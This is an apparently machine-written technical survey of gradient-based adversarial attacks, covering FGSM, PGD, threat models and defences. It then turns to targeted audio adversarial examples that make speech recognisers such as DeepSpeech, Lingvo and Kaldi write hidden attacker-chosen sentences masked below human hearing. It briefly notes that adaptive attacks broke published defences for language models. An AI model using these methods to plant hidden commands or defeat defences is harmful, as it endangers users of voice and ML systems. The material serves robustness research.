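# Gradient-based adversarial attacks on speech systems, robots, recommender systems and reasoning models

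## What a gradient-based attack is and what each domain changes

A gradient-based adversarial attack uses a machine-learning model's own gradients to make it fail. Training a neural network adjusts its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. A training program measures the network's error with a single number, the loss, and computes the gradient of the loss, which gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would change if that weight increased a little. It then moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. An attacker instead keeps the weights fixed and computes the gradient with respect to the input, which shows how to change each pixel of a picture or each sample of a recording to cause a mistake.

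An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose so that a model gives a wrong or attacker-chosen output. The perturbation is the change the attacker adds, and the budget is the limit on that change.

The method was developed mainly on image classifiers, programs that assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a paper first published in 2013, used gradient descent to alter handwritten digits and malicious PDF files until a classifier put them in the wrong class. At about the same time, Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that deep networks misclassified altered photographs that people could not distinguish from the correctly classified originals, and that one altered photograph often misled several networks. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining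 and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the slow search used in that work with a single step. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, returned to many steps and built the search into training. Images suited this work because the problem was easy to state. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, recall that the goal was a misclassification, the attacker could make only a small change to each pixel, and the measure was accuracy on a test set.

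### The recipe

The attacker begins by choosing a loss that is low when the attack succeeds. If the aim is one particular wrong answer $c$, the usual choice is the model's ordinary training loss, computed as though $c$ were correct. If any wrong answer will do, the attacker takes the loss on the correct answer $y$ and reverses its sign. The rest is a loop: compute the gradient of the chosen loss with respect to the input, take a step that lowers the loss, and, if the step has left the budget, return to the nearest permitted point. With $x$ for the original input, $\delta$ for the perturbation and $\ell$ for the attacker's loss, one round is

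$$\delta \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}_{\epsilon}\big(\delta - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{\delta}\,\ell(x+\delta))\big)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and "sign" replaces each entry of the gradient with +1 or −1, according to its direction. The budget caps the change to any single coordinate at $\epsilon$, which is a limit on the max-norm, $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$. Clipping returns any larger change to the cap, so under a limit of 0.1, a change of 0.12 becomes 0.1. *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Qin, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) applies this update to sound.

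The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues is the shortest version. It takes one step, as long as the budget allows:

$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y))$$

Here $L$ is the training loss and $\theta$ is the weights. The sign is plus because this attacker wants to raise the loss on the correct answer. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, an attack with a budget of a quarter of the brightness range raised the error rate to 99.9% for a simple linear classifier and 89.4% for a deeper network. A change of that size is visible, but people can still read the digits.

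Projected gradient descent repeats the step and returns to the budget each time. In the notation of Mądry and colleagues, where $S$ is the set of allowed perturbations and $\Pi$ is the return to it,

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big)$$

To aim at a chosen answer $c$, the attacker replaces $y$ with $c$ and the plus with a minus. This sign is worth checking in the papers. For instance, *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Speech Recognition Systems* (Żelasko, Joshi and colleagues, 2021) describes a step that lowers the loss on the attacker's phrase but prints it with a plus.

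Repetition helps because a gradient is accurate only near the point where the attacker computed it. After a long step on a curved function, the old gradient may point in the wrong direction, so the attacker computes a new one. Mądry and colleagues started the procedure from 100,000 random points around each of a few images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, but acknowledged that rare, isolated points of much higher loss might exist.

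*Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) gives the one-step solution for two other budgets. Under a limit on the perturbation's overall Euclidean length (the L2 norm), the best step is proportional to the gradient itself. Under a limit on the sum of all absolute changes (the L1 norm), the attacker uses the whole budget on the few coordinates that affect the loss most. Another variant replaces the fixed limit with a size penalty in the loss and searches for the smallest perturbation that works.

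### Why small changes add up

Suppose a linear classifier computes the score $0.5x_1 - 0.3x_2 + 0.2x_3$ and answers "yes" when the score is positive. The gradient of the score is the list of weights, (0.5, −0.3, 0.2), for every input. If an attacker wants a "yes" and can change each coordinate by at most 0.1, the best attack raises the first and third coordinates by 0.1 and lowers the second by 0.1. This raises the score by 0.1 × (0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2) = 0.1, the largest increase the limit allows. An input that scored −0.08 now scores +0.02, so the answer changes to "yes".

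With three coordinates that is a modest gain. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that in general the score can move by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight and $n$ is the number of coordinates. The limit on each coordinate stays the same while the total effect grows with $n$. One second of audio at 16 kHz has 16,000 coordinates. Keep the average weight of the example, one third, and cut the limit a hundredfold to 0.001: the score can still move by about 5.3, more than fifty times as far as before. (The sum assumes that weights do not shrink as inputs get longer, which training does not guarantee.)

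Random noise of the same size changes the score far less because its effects across coordinates mostly cancel. The average change is zero, and if all weights have equal size, the typical change grows only with the square root of $n$. At 16,000 coordinates, the aligned perturbation then changes the score about 126 times as much as typical noise, so a model that handles noise well may still fail under attack. On MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues found that networks trained on randomly perturbed digits still misread 86% to 90% of fast-gradient-sign examples, compared with 17.9% for a network trained on such examples.

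Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this claim by finding where a network's linear pieces begin and end along a line through an input. The original input and its adversarial example lay on different pieces, and the attack direction crossed more boundaries between them than a random direction did. The multiplication by $n$ is still a reason why many coordinates help an attacker, but the linear explanation is at best an incomplete account of what goes wrong inside a trained network.

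### What the attacker wants, knows and can touch

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) says every study of a defence should state a threat model, which specifies the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Without one, readers can't tell what result would count against the defence.

Attack goals are mainly divided into targeted, where the attacker wants one chosen output, and untargeted, where any wrong output will do. Targeted attacks are harder, so papers that propose attacks tend to report targeted success, which implies that the attack could also succeed untargeted. Papers that propose defences tend to test against untargeted attacks, because a defence that stops those should also stop targeted ones.

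Attackers' access to a model ranges from white-box to black-box. A white-box attacker can see the model's weights and compute gradients, while a black-box attacker has only the model's responses to work from. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) further divides black-box access by whether the attacker receives the model's scores for every possible answer or only the final output.

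A black-box attacker can still use gradients by taking them from a surrogate model, which the attacker can see and uses in place of the hidden one. Biggio and colleagues described building a surrogate by collecting data of the right kind, having the hidden classifier label them, and training a new classifier on those labels. This approach depends on transfer, which is when an attack succeeds on a model or task it was not optimised for.

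Most perturbations are made for a single input, but a universal perturbation works on many different inputs, so the attacker can compute it once in advance. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, made one for each of six image networks. Each changed its network's label on 78% to 94% of pictures not used to compute it, depending on the network. The perturbations also transferred to the other networks, but less effectively. The one made for VGG-19 changed 77.8% of that network's labels and between 53.6% and 73.5% of the labels of the other five.

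Poisoning attacks a model by altering its training data. The review *Wild Patterns* (2017) distinguishes it from evasion, which alters the inputs to a trained model. Gradients are harder to obtain for poisoning because the altered data affect the output only through retraining. This makes poisoning a bilevel optimization problem, in which the model's training is nested inside the attacker's search for harmful data.

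Finally, an attacker may have to send the perturbation through the physical world, where camera angle, lighting or echo can ruin it. Expectation over transformation is the standard answer: optimise the average loss over random distortions, so that the perturbation survives most of them. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, who introduced it, maximise

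$$\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[\log P(c \mid t(x'))\big]$$

where $t$ is a distortion from a chosen collection $T$ and $P(c \mid t(x'))$ is the probability the classifier gives to the attacker's class after that distortion. At each step the attacker samples some distortions and averages their gradients. The group 3D-printed a turtle with a pattern optimised in this way and photographed it 100 times from many viewpoints. The classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 photographs and a turtle in 2. Robustness has a price, since a wider range of distortions generally calls for a larger perturbation. For sound, the distortions can be simulated rooms.

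### Defences and the need for adaptive tests

Adversarial training means training a model on attacked inputs so that it learns to resist them. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a contest between two optimisations, in which the attacker picks the worst allowed perturbation and the trainer picks weights that keep even that loss low:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

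On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, their model kept 46% accuracy under the strongest attacks they tried. Accuracy under attack has improved slowly since then. *Auto-ART* (2026) used ten published models from RobustBench, a public ranking for this task. Their recorded accuracy ranged from 43.21% to 70.69% when attacks could change each pixel by up to 8/255 of the brightness range. RobustBench lists 98 models in that setting, according to *VanillaBench* (2026), which examines how much accuracy such models lose on unaltered images. Rando and colleagues call even this "toy" problem largely unsolved.

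A certified defence comes with a proof that covers every attack within a stated budget, but only within that budget. Żelasko and colleagues note that randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to the input, has a proof only for L2 budgets, though they found that it also helped against max-norm attacks.

Every other defence is supported only by tests, which are only as reliable as the attacks they use. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it faces. Carlini and colleagues argue that studies should assume an attacker with this knowledge, following the old principle from cryptography that a system's security must not depend on keeping its design secret. The defender also has to show that no attack works, because an attacker needs only one that does.

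Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at one leading conference. Seven relied on what the paper calls obfuscated gradients, meaning that they made the gradient useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples. Some passed the input through a clean-up step with no usable derivative. The researchers ran that step as usual but computed the gradient as if it had left the input unchanged. Other defences added randomness, which the researchers averaged out using expectation over transformation. Their attacks defeated six of the seven defences completely and one partly. The adversarially trained model of Mądry and colleagues, also among the nine, kept 47% accuracy under attack, in line with its original claim.

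Adaptive tests then became customary. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) still substantially lowered the claimed accuracy of all thirteen newer defences they examined, even though nearly all had come with adaptive tests. Many of those tests had reused an attack built for an earlier defence. The group concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) is a benchmark that tests this by scoring language models on how well they break image defences unaided.

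The same thing happened with language models. Nasr and colleagues broke twelve recent defences. Their attack success rate was above 90% against most of them, while the original papers had mostly reported rates near zero. Gradients were only one of their tools, and one they judged unreliable on text. An adaptive attack doesn't always take much skill, either. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) describes a layered defence for a system that looks up documents, and an attacker can defeat it by reading its published thresholds.

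The choice of adaptive attack matters too. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) tests its defence against an attacker who averages repeated outputs. Averaging cancels random noise, but this defence adds a fixed distortion to the scores, which averaging doesn't remove. Passing that test is therefore weak evidence that the defence would stop an attacker who works out the distortion, though the paper also runs a second adaptive attack.

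### Five questions for each domain

Researchers have applied the same method to speech recognisers, which turn sound into text; robot controllers, which turn observations into movements; recommender systems, which rank items; and reasoning models, which write intermediate text, called the reasoning trace, before a final answer. The formulas stay almost the same, but what goes into them changes, and five questions show how.

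1. What can the attacker alter? The image studies mostly let the attacker set every pixel directly, a degree of control that few real attackers have.
2. How does the gradient reach it? A classifier is differentiable all the way from its pixels to its scores. Where the attacker has to choose among whole words, or act through a training run, the path is broken or very long.
3. What counts as unnoticed? A cap on pixel changes is a rough stand-in for human eyesight. Carlini and colleagues grant that it matches real threats poorly, and defend it on the ground that a model which fails under so narrow a budget will almost certainly fail under a more realistic one.
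4. What lies between the attack and the model? In the standard image test there is nothing. Anything that does intervene may weaken the perturbation, and expectation over transformation helps only with distortions the attacker can simulate.
5. How do researchers measure harm? For a classifier they count wrong labels. A system that acts over time, or serves many people at once, can produce many altered outputs with little damage, or a few with a great deal.

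## Making a speech recogniser write a chosen sentence

A speech recogniser takes in a long list of numbers, much as an image classifier does, but it returns a sentence instead of one label from a fixed list. To make it write a chosen sentence, an attacker needs a loss that measures how far the recogniser is from writing that sentence, and the gradient of that loss with respect to the sound. Speech researchers had developed a suitable loss for training recognisers by 2006. Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, computed its gradient all the way back to the recording and used it to make a recogniser called DeepSpeech write whatever sentence they chose.

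### From sound to text

A digital recording, or waveform, is a list of sound-pressure measurements called samples. DeepSpeech reads 16,000 samples per second, divides the waveform into 50 frames per second, and measures how strong each frame is at different frequencies. A transformation called the mel-frequency cepstrum condenses those strengths into a short list of numbers, the frame's features. Gong and Poellabauer (2017), in *Crafting Adversarial Examples For Speech Paralinguistics Applications*, give a typical range of 13 to 39 features for a frame of 20 to 40 milliseconds, which contains 160 to 320 samples at 8,000 samples per second. This step discards information, so nobody can recover the exact waveform from the features.

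A neural network then processes the features in order and, for every frame, outputs a probability for each letter, for the space, and for a "blank", which stands for no character. The network is recurrent, meaning it carries a running summary from frame to frame, so its output for one frame can depend on others.

Finally, a decoder turns the frame probabilities into text. Greedy decoding takes the likeliest symbol in each frame. Beam search keeps many partial sentences in play and extends the most promising ones. Hannun, Case and colleagues (2014), in *Deep Speech*, the original design, typically kept 1,000 to 8,000 candidates and ranked them with the help of a language model, which scores how plausible a string of words is. Their decoder looks for the text $c$ with the highest value of

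$$Q(c) = \log P(c \mid x) + \alpha \log P_{\mathrm{lm}}(c) + \beta\,\mathrm{words}(c)$$

where $x$ is the recording, $P_{\mathrm{lm}}$ is the language model's probability, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how much the language model and the number of words count. In one of their examples the network alone wrote "bostin", and the language model changed it to "boston".

### A loss for a whole sentence

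An image classifier with a thousand classes computes a score for each class. A speech recogniser cannot compute a separate score for every possible transcript, because a text of 20 characters, drawn from 26 letters and the space, has about $4 \times 10^{28}$ possible forms. A transcript also does not show which audio frames correspond to each letter, and a fixed rule such as "one letter every ten frames" would fail because people speak at different speeds.

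Connectionist temporal classification (CTC), which Graves, Fernández and colleagues (2006) introduced, solves both problems. It considers alignments, which assign one symbol, either a letter or a blank, to every frame. CTC converts an alignment to text by merging neighbouring repeats and then deleting the blanks. With a dash for the blank, "aab--b" becomes "abb". Double letters need a blank between them, since "hello" would otherwise become "helo".

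The probability of an alignment is the product of its symbols' probabilities, frame by frame. The probability of a text $p$ is the sum over all the alignments that reduce to it, and the loss is the negative logarithm of that sum:

$$\Pr(p \mid y) = \sum_{\pi \in \Pi(p,y)} \prod_i y^i_{\pi_i}, \qquad L_{\mathrm{CTC}} = -\log \Pr(p \mid y)$$

Here $y^i_{\pi_i}$ is the probability the network assigns to the symbol that alignment $\pi$ puts in frame $i$, and $\Pi(p,y)$ is the set of alignments for $p$.

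In a two-frame recording, for example, the letter "a" might have probability 0.6 in the first frame and 0.5 in the second, with the blank having the rest in each frame.

| Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Probability | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | a | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 | "a" |
| a | blank | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 | "a" |
| blank | a | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 | "a" |
| blank | blank | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 | nothing |

The text "a" has total probability 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.8, and its loss is −ln 0.8, or 0.22. An attacker who wants the recogniser to write nothing starts with a loss of −ln 0.2, or 1.61. If a small change to the sound raises the blank's probability in the first frame from 0.4 to 0.5, the probability of an empty transcript rises to 0.25 and the loss falls to 1.39. Every such change alters the loss, even while the transcript stays the same, so gradient descent can use the loss to guide the attack.

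Real recordings have far too many alignments to list. *Sequence Modeling With CTC* (Hannun, 2017) gives the number for $T$ frames and $U$ letters, with no doubled letters, as $\binom{T+U}{T-U}$. Two frames and one letter give 3, as in the table, while 100 frames and 50 letters give about $2 \times 10^{40}$. Graves and colleagues avoided listing them by using dynamic programming. Alignments that have reached the same point in the text at the same frame can share one running total, so the program updates a few totals per letter at each frame instead of following every path. The whole calculation consists of sums and products, so it has a gradient.

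Multiplying the frames' probabilities assumes that, given the recording, the symbol in each frame is independent of the symbols in the others. This assumption describes language poorly, which is one reason a separate language model helps. *Graph Connectionist Temporal Classification for Phoneme Recognition* (2025) still uses this approximation, along with the same merging rule, to recognise the individual sounds of speech.

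Greedy decoding picks the most likely alignment and ignores the sum over alignments. Suppose that in each of two frames the blank has probability 0.6 and "a" has 0.4. The most likely alignment is two blanks, with probability 0.36, so a greedy decoder writes nothing. But the three alignments that produce "a" have a total probability of 0.64, so a beam search that adds them writes "a".

### Earlier attempts

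The first attacks on voice systems synthesised new sounds rather than disguising a command as other speech, and they could not start from an existing recording. In *Cocaine Noodles*, Vaidya, Zhang and colleagues looked for weaknesses arising from differences between human and machine speech recognition. In *Hidden Voice Commands*, Carlini, Mishra and colleagues (2016) made noises that people could not understand but devices recognised as commands.

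In *Houdini* (2017), Cisse, Neverova and colleagues started from recordings and tried to raise the word error rate, which is the number of words a recogniser substitutes, drops or inserts, divided by the length of the correct transcript. This rate changes in jumps and has no useful gradient, so they multiplied it by a smooth term that depends on the difference between the network's scores for its own output and for the reference text. In untargeted attacks on 2,620 recordings, at the smallest perturbation limit tested, this loss produced 2.3 times the word error rate that the CTC loss did. Targeted attacks worked only when the target phrase sounded like the original. For example, they tried to make a recording about Saint Francis Xavier transcribe as "a green thank saint frenzier" and got "a green thanked saint fredstus savia". Cisse and colleagues concluded that targeted attacks were much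 harder on speech than on the vision systems they had also tried.

Gong and Poellabauer attacked classifiers that guess a speaker's gender, emotion or identity. One obstacle they met, which also mattered for transcription, was the step that converts audio into features. Some earlier attackers had altered the features and then rebuilt a waveform from them, but rebuilding alone damaged the sound. In a test, ten listeners called rebuilt clips natural in only 6% of their responses, even though the clips contained no perturbation. Gong and Poellabauer therefore altered the waveform directly, using networks that take it as input without hand-designed features.

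The other obstacle was the recurrent network. The gradient shrank at each step back through time and was close to zero for roughly the first 60,000 of a clip's 96,000 samples. The attack therefore used gradients from a non-recurrent surrogate model. Two gradient-sign steps on the surrogate raised the recurrent emotion classifier's error from 16% to 48%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

DeepSpeech is also recurrent, but the analysis assumes a single output at the end of the recording. A CTC recogniser like DeepSpeech has an output at every frame, and the loss depends on all of them, so there is a short path from the loss to each part of the sound. This is probably why Carlini and Wagner could use the network's own gradient to attack it.

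In *Did you hear that?*, Alzantot, Balaji and Srivastava (2018) used a genetic algorithm instead of gradients because they believed that the feature step could not be differentiated efficiently. The algorithm keeps a population of noisy copies of a recording, scores each by the probability the model gives to the target word, combines the best and adds new random noise. It turned one spoken command into another in 87% of 4,500 attempts. The method has the advantage that the attacker needs only the model's scores. However, the attempts covered just ten single-word commands, so the task was much closer to labelling images than to transcribing speech.

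### Carlini and Wagner's attack

Carlini and Wagner differentiated through the feature-extraction step as if it were another layer of the network. This gave them a gradient for every sample of the waveform, and they adjusted the whole recording at once. They counted an attack as successful only if the transcript matched the target sentence exactly.

They measured the perturbation $\delta$ by its loudest sample relative to the loudest sample of the recording $x$, in decibels:

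$$\mathrm{dB}_x(\delta) = 20\log_{10}\max_i|\delta_i| - 20\log_{10}\max_i|x_i|$$

A quieter perturbation has a more negative value, and every 20 dB is a factor of ten in amplitude. This measure is the max-norm budget from the image studies on a logarithmic scale, and it only roughly approximates what people can hear.

Using that maximum directly as the quantity to minimise made the search oscillate. Carlini and Wagner instead minimised the perturbation's total energy together with the loss, and imposed the loudness limit $\tau$ separately:

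$$\min_\delta\; \|\delta\|_2^2 + c\,L_{\mathrm{CTC}}(x+\delta,\,t) \quad\text{such that}\quad \mathrm{dB}_x(\delta)\le\tau$$

$t$ is the target sentence, and $c$ sets the balance between keeping the perturbation quiet and making it succeed. The search starts with a high limit $\tau$. Each time it finds a perturbation that works, it lowers $\tau$ and continues from that perturbation. It stops when it can't find one that works within the new limit.

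They tested this attack on the first 100 test recordings of Common Voice, a public speech collection, with ten wrong target sentences for each recording. All the attacks succeeded. The mean distortion was −31 dB, which means the perturbation's peak was about a thirty-fifth of the recording's, and 95% of cases fell between −15 and −45 dB. Each extra character in the target required about 0.1 dB more distortion, while longer original recordings were easier to attack.

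A second stage made the perturbation quieter. The CTC loss has a wasteful property for an attacker: it keeps rewarding letters that are already right. If the target is "ABCD" and the recogniser writes "ABCX", only the last letter has to change, but minimising the loss also makes the "A" more like an "A". Carlini and Wagner wanted a loss that drops to zero once the desired symbol leads in its frame. With $y_s$ for the score of symbol $s$ and $k$ for the desired symbol, it is

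$$\ell(y,k) = \max\Big(\max_{s\neq k} y_s - y_k,\; 0\Big)$$

If the desired letter scores 0.3 and its nearest rival 0.5, the loss is 0.2. If they score 0.7 and 0.2, the loss is zero, and the optimiser can work on other parts of the objective. The paper prints the two scores in the opposite order, which would reward making the desired letter less likely, but its text makes the intention clear.

This loss requires an alignment that assigns a symbol to each frame, and trying every alignment is infeasible. The attack therefore takes the most likely symbol in each frame of the first stage's result. It holds that alignment fixed and restarts from the same adversarial example. Each symbol also gets its own weight in place of the single constant $c$, because some characters are harder to produce than others and a single constant would have to be large enough for the hardest. The mean distortion fell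 to −38 dB, less than half the earlier amplitude.

The quieter perturbation worked reliably only against greedy decoding. The second stage makes each desired symbol just slightly more probable than the alternatives, which is enough for a greedy decoder because it picks the most probable symbol at each step. A beam search adds up the probabilities of many alignments for each candidate text, so another text may have a higher total than the attacker's. Carlini and Wagner found that beam search often produced text closer to the target than to the original sentence, but not an exact match.

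### Music, silence and the cost of an attack

The same method works on other sounds and with other targets. The table gives the distortion for each and the peak amplitude it implies.

| Attack | Distortion | Perturbation's peak, relative to the original's |
|---|---|---|
| Speech to a chosen sentence, first stage | −31 dB (mean) | 2.8% |
| The same after the second stage | −38 dB (mean) | 1.3% |
| Speech to text at 50 characters a second | −18 dB (mean) | 12.6% |
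| Classical music to a chosen sentence | −20 dB (mean) | 10% |
| Speech to an empty transcript | below −45 dB | under 0.6% |

DeepSpeech can write at most 50 characters per second, because it processes 50 frames per second and each frame can supply at most one character. A five-second clip can therefore carry up to 250 characters. When the target text has this maximum length, the only possible alignment is the text itself, so the attacker can use the second-stage loss from the beginning.

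The music clips, which contained no speech, took up to 20,000 steps of gradient descent, compared with at most 5,000 for speech. Silencing a speaker was the easiest task, and Carlini and Wagner use this to explain why longer recordings are easier to attack. A long recording already contains many sounds, so the attacker can suppress the unwanted ones and keep a sequence close to the target, whereas a short recording requires the attacker to create new letters.

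Generating one adversarial example took about an hour on a single consumer graphics card, and preparing ten at once cut this to a few minutes each. That is fast enough for an attacker who can prepare a file in advance, but far too slow for altering live speech.

A single gradient step could produce untargeted errors but was not enough to produce the target sentence. The loss at first fell faster in the fast gradient sign direction than on the straight line towards a known adversarial example, but it soon levelled off well above the value at which the target sentence appears. Carlini and Wagner attributed this to curvature introduced by feature extraction and the recurrent layers. They offered the result as preliminary evidence that the near-linear behaviour Goodfellow and colleagues described in image networks does not carry over to speech.

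### What the attack did not show

Carlini and Wagner had full access to the model and fed their files directly into it. The adversarial examples stopped working when a loudspeaker played them to a microphone. Random noise too weak to disturb ordinary transcription stopped the quietest examples from producing the target sentence. Expectation over transformation made the examples robust to noise at −30 dB, but the perturbation had to be about 10 dB louder. For robustness to MP3 compression, it had to be about 15 dB louder. Carlini and Wagner handled the compression with the same substitute gradient as in their work on obfuscated gradients.

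They attacked only one recogniser, Mozilla's *Project DeepSpeech*, and left open whether such perturbations transfer to others. That project is now discontinued, and large recognisers such as OpenAI's Whisper have a different design. The result is best read as proof that a targeted attack on whole sentences is possible, and it provides little evidence about the risk to home voice assistants.

In *Targeted Adversarial Examples for Black Box Audio Systems*, Taori, Kamsetty and colleagues (2018) attacked DeepSpeech using its output scores but not its gradients. They began with a genetic algorithm. Once the transcript was within two character edits of the target, they estimated the gradient by slightly changing individual audio samples and measuring the effect on the CTC loss. A complete estimate for a five-second clip would take 80,000 queries, so they changed only 100 randomly chosen samples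 in each round.

Taori and colleagues used targets of two common words and a greedy decoder. After at most 3,000 rounds, 35% of the transcripts matched the target exactly, and the average transcript was 2.3 character edits away. Carlini and Wagner had reached 100% on whole sentences. Most of the failures were near misses, and Taori and colleagues expected more rounds to turn some of them into exact matches, but with a louder perturbation.

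## Keeping the added sound unheard and making it work through the air

People could still hear Carlini and Wagner's perturbations, which also failed when a loudspeaker played them to a microphone. Researchers have since found good ways to fix each problem separately. Fixing both at once is harder, because a perturbation that still works when played through the air usually has to be louder.

### Why a small change can be audible

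A max-norm budget allows the same maximum change to every audio sample, so the optimiser tends to add faint noise throughout the recording, including the pauses, where no speech covers it. Qin and colleagues played volunteers clips one at a time and asked whether they heard any background noise. The volunteers reported noise in 19% of the unaltered recordings and 66% of those made with Carlini and Wagner's method.

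The budget also ignores frequency, which strongly affects what people hear. A loud sound makes quieter sounds at nearby frequencies inaudible, an effect called auditory masking. MP3 compression uses this effect to discard parts of a recording that nobody would hear. An attacker can put the perturbation in those parts.

To keep the added sound unheard, the attacker computes a masking threshold, which is the strongest sound that would go unheard at each frequency and moment. Qin and colleagues cut the recording into overlapping windows of about an eighth of a second and measured how strong each frequency was in each window. A file has no fixed playback volume, so they set the strongest frequency to 96 dB and measured everything else relative to it. They then picked out the maskers, which are peaks loud enough to hear and stronger than anything close to them in frequency. Each masker raises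 the threshold at nearby frequencies, with less effect further away. The full threshold combines the effects of all the maskers with the faintest sound a person can hear in silence.

By their formulas, an 80 dB tone at 1,000 Hz hides a sound of up to about 64 dB at 1,100 Hz and 54 dB at 900 Hz, but only 16 dB at 2,000 Hz.

### Hiding the perturbation under the speech

Qin and colleagues added a penalty to the attacker's loss for any part of the perturbation that rises above the threshold:

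$$\ell(x,\delta,y) = \ell_{\mathrm{net}}(f(x+\delta),y) + \alpha\,\ell_\theta(x,\delta), \qquad \ell_\theta = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}\max\big(p_\delta(k)-\theta_x(k),\,0\big)$$

Here $\ell_{\mathrm{net}}$ is the recogniser's training loss for the target sentence $y$, $p_\delta(k)$ is the perturbation's strength in decibels at frequency $k$, $\theta_x(k)$ is the recording's masking threshold at that frequency, $K$ is the number of frequencies, and $\alpha$ is the penalty's weight. The penalty uses a hinge function, which is zero up to the threshold and rises steadily above it.

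Suppose the recording is the 80 dB tone, and the perturbation has a strength of 60 dB at 1,100 Hz and 20 dB at 2,000 Hz. The first component lies 4 dB below the threshold and costs nothing. The second lies about 4 dB above it and adds 4 to the sum, although its amplitude is a hundred times smaller. Gradient descent on this penalty reduces the exposed component and leaves the covered one alone. (In their program, the group compared powers instead of decibels, because the logarithm made the gradients unstable.)

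Minimising the whole loss from the start worked badly, because it is hard to push a large perturbation below the threshold while also changing the transcript. The attack therefore has two stages. The first sets $\alpha$ to zero and, as Carlini and Wagner did, gradually tightens a loudness limit to find a small perturbation that produces the target sentence. The second removes the limit and adds the penalty. It raises $\alpha$ to make the perturbation harder to hear as long as the transcript matches the target, and lowers $\alpha$ when it doesn't.

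The attack targeted Lingvo, a speech recogniser that outputs its transcript piece by piece and is trained with an ordinary classification loss instead of CTC. It made Lingvo output the attacker's full chosen sentence for all 1,000 test recordings. Lingvo transcribed only 58.6% of the unaltered recordings without any error.

Qin and colleagues recruited 80 people online and asked them to wear headphones. Listeners reported noise in 23% of the masked examples and 19% of the clean recordings, a difference that was not statistically significant. In a stricter test, listeners compared the original and altered clips side by side and picked the original as more natural 66% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They judged the two clips identical 76% of the time, compared with 85% for two copies of the same file.

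Ettenhofer, Schulze and Pizzi (2023) show even more clearly, in *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples*, that a larger perturbation can be harder to hear. They attacked a recogniser built with the SpeechBrain toolkit, using either a penalty on the perturbation's size or a masking penalty. The masked perturbations had about 37 times the power of the others on average, yet the 25 listeners called 36% of the masked clips clean, compared with 14% of the clips with size-penalised perturbations and 82% of the originals.

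Researchers now also use the masking penalty outside attacks on transcription. For example, *E2E-VGuard* (2025) applies it to perturbations that protect people's voice recordings from speech-synthesis systems.

### An earlier method for Kaldi

*Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* (Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues, 2018) had already used masking against Kaldi, a widely used open-source toolkit. A Kaldi recogniser uses a neural network to estimate which speech sound each frame contains, and a separate search to find the most likely words.

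Their method changes the gradient instead of the loss. For each frequency and frame, the program calculates how far the perturbation is below the threshold and converts that distance to a factor between 0 and 1. It multiplies the gradient by this factor, so the perturbation stops changing wherever it has reached the threshold. Because the thresholds proved very tight, the attacker can also allow the perturbation to exceed them by a chosen number of decibels.

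The attacker must also decide when each sound of the target sentence should occur. Schönherr and colleagues used forced alignment, a standard tool that finds the timing at which a text best fits a recording. They measured word error rate against the attacker's sentence, so a low rate means a successful attack. The rate was 1.43% without hearing thresholds and 64.29% with thresholds and a 20 dB tolerance. Forced alignment lowered the second rate to 36.43% and also reduced the audible noise. With no tolerance, the rate after 500 steps was 138%, because the recogniser wrote many extra words. When the program could run for up to 5,000 steps, 91% to 98% of attempts produced the exact sentence, depending on the tolerance and the kind of audio.

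In a soundproof room, 22 listeners typed what they heard. Their word error rate was 12.59% for original recordings and 12.61% for altered ones, and nobody made out the hidden sentence. However, another 30 listeners who compared sound quality directly usually rated the original higher. A listener may understand the speech perfectly and still notice noise. *Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?* (2025) uses the same kind of adjustable tolerance, from 0 to 40 dB, in attacks on programs that remove noise from speech.

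### What a room does to a recording

Both groups' masked examples went into the recogniser as files. When a loudspeaker plays a file, the microphone records the direct sound and then many weaker echoes from the walls and furniture. If someone played a single sharp click, the microphone would record the room impulse response $h$, a list of the strengths and delays of all these arrivals. Any other sound $x$ reaches the microphone as a sum of delayed copies, an operation called convolution:

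$$x_h(n) = \sum_{m} h(m)\,x(n-m)$$

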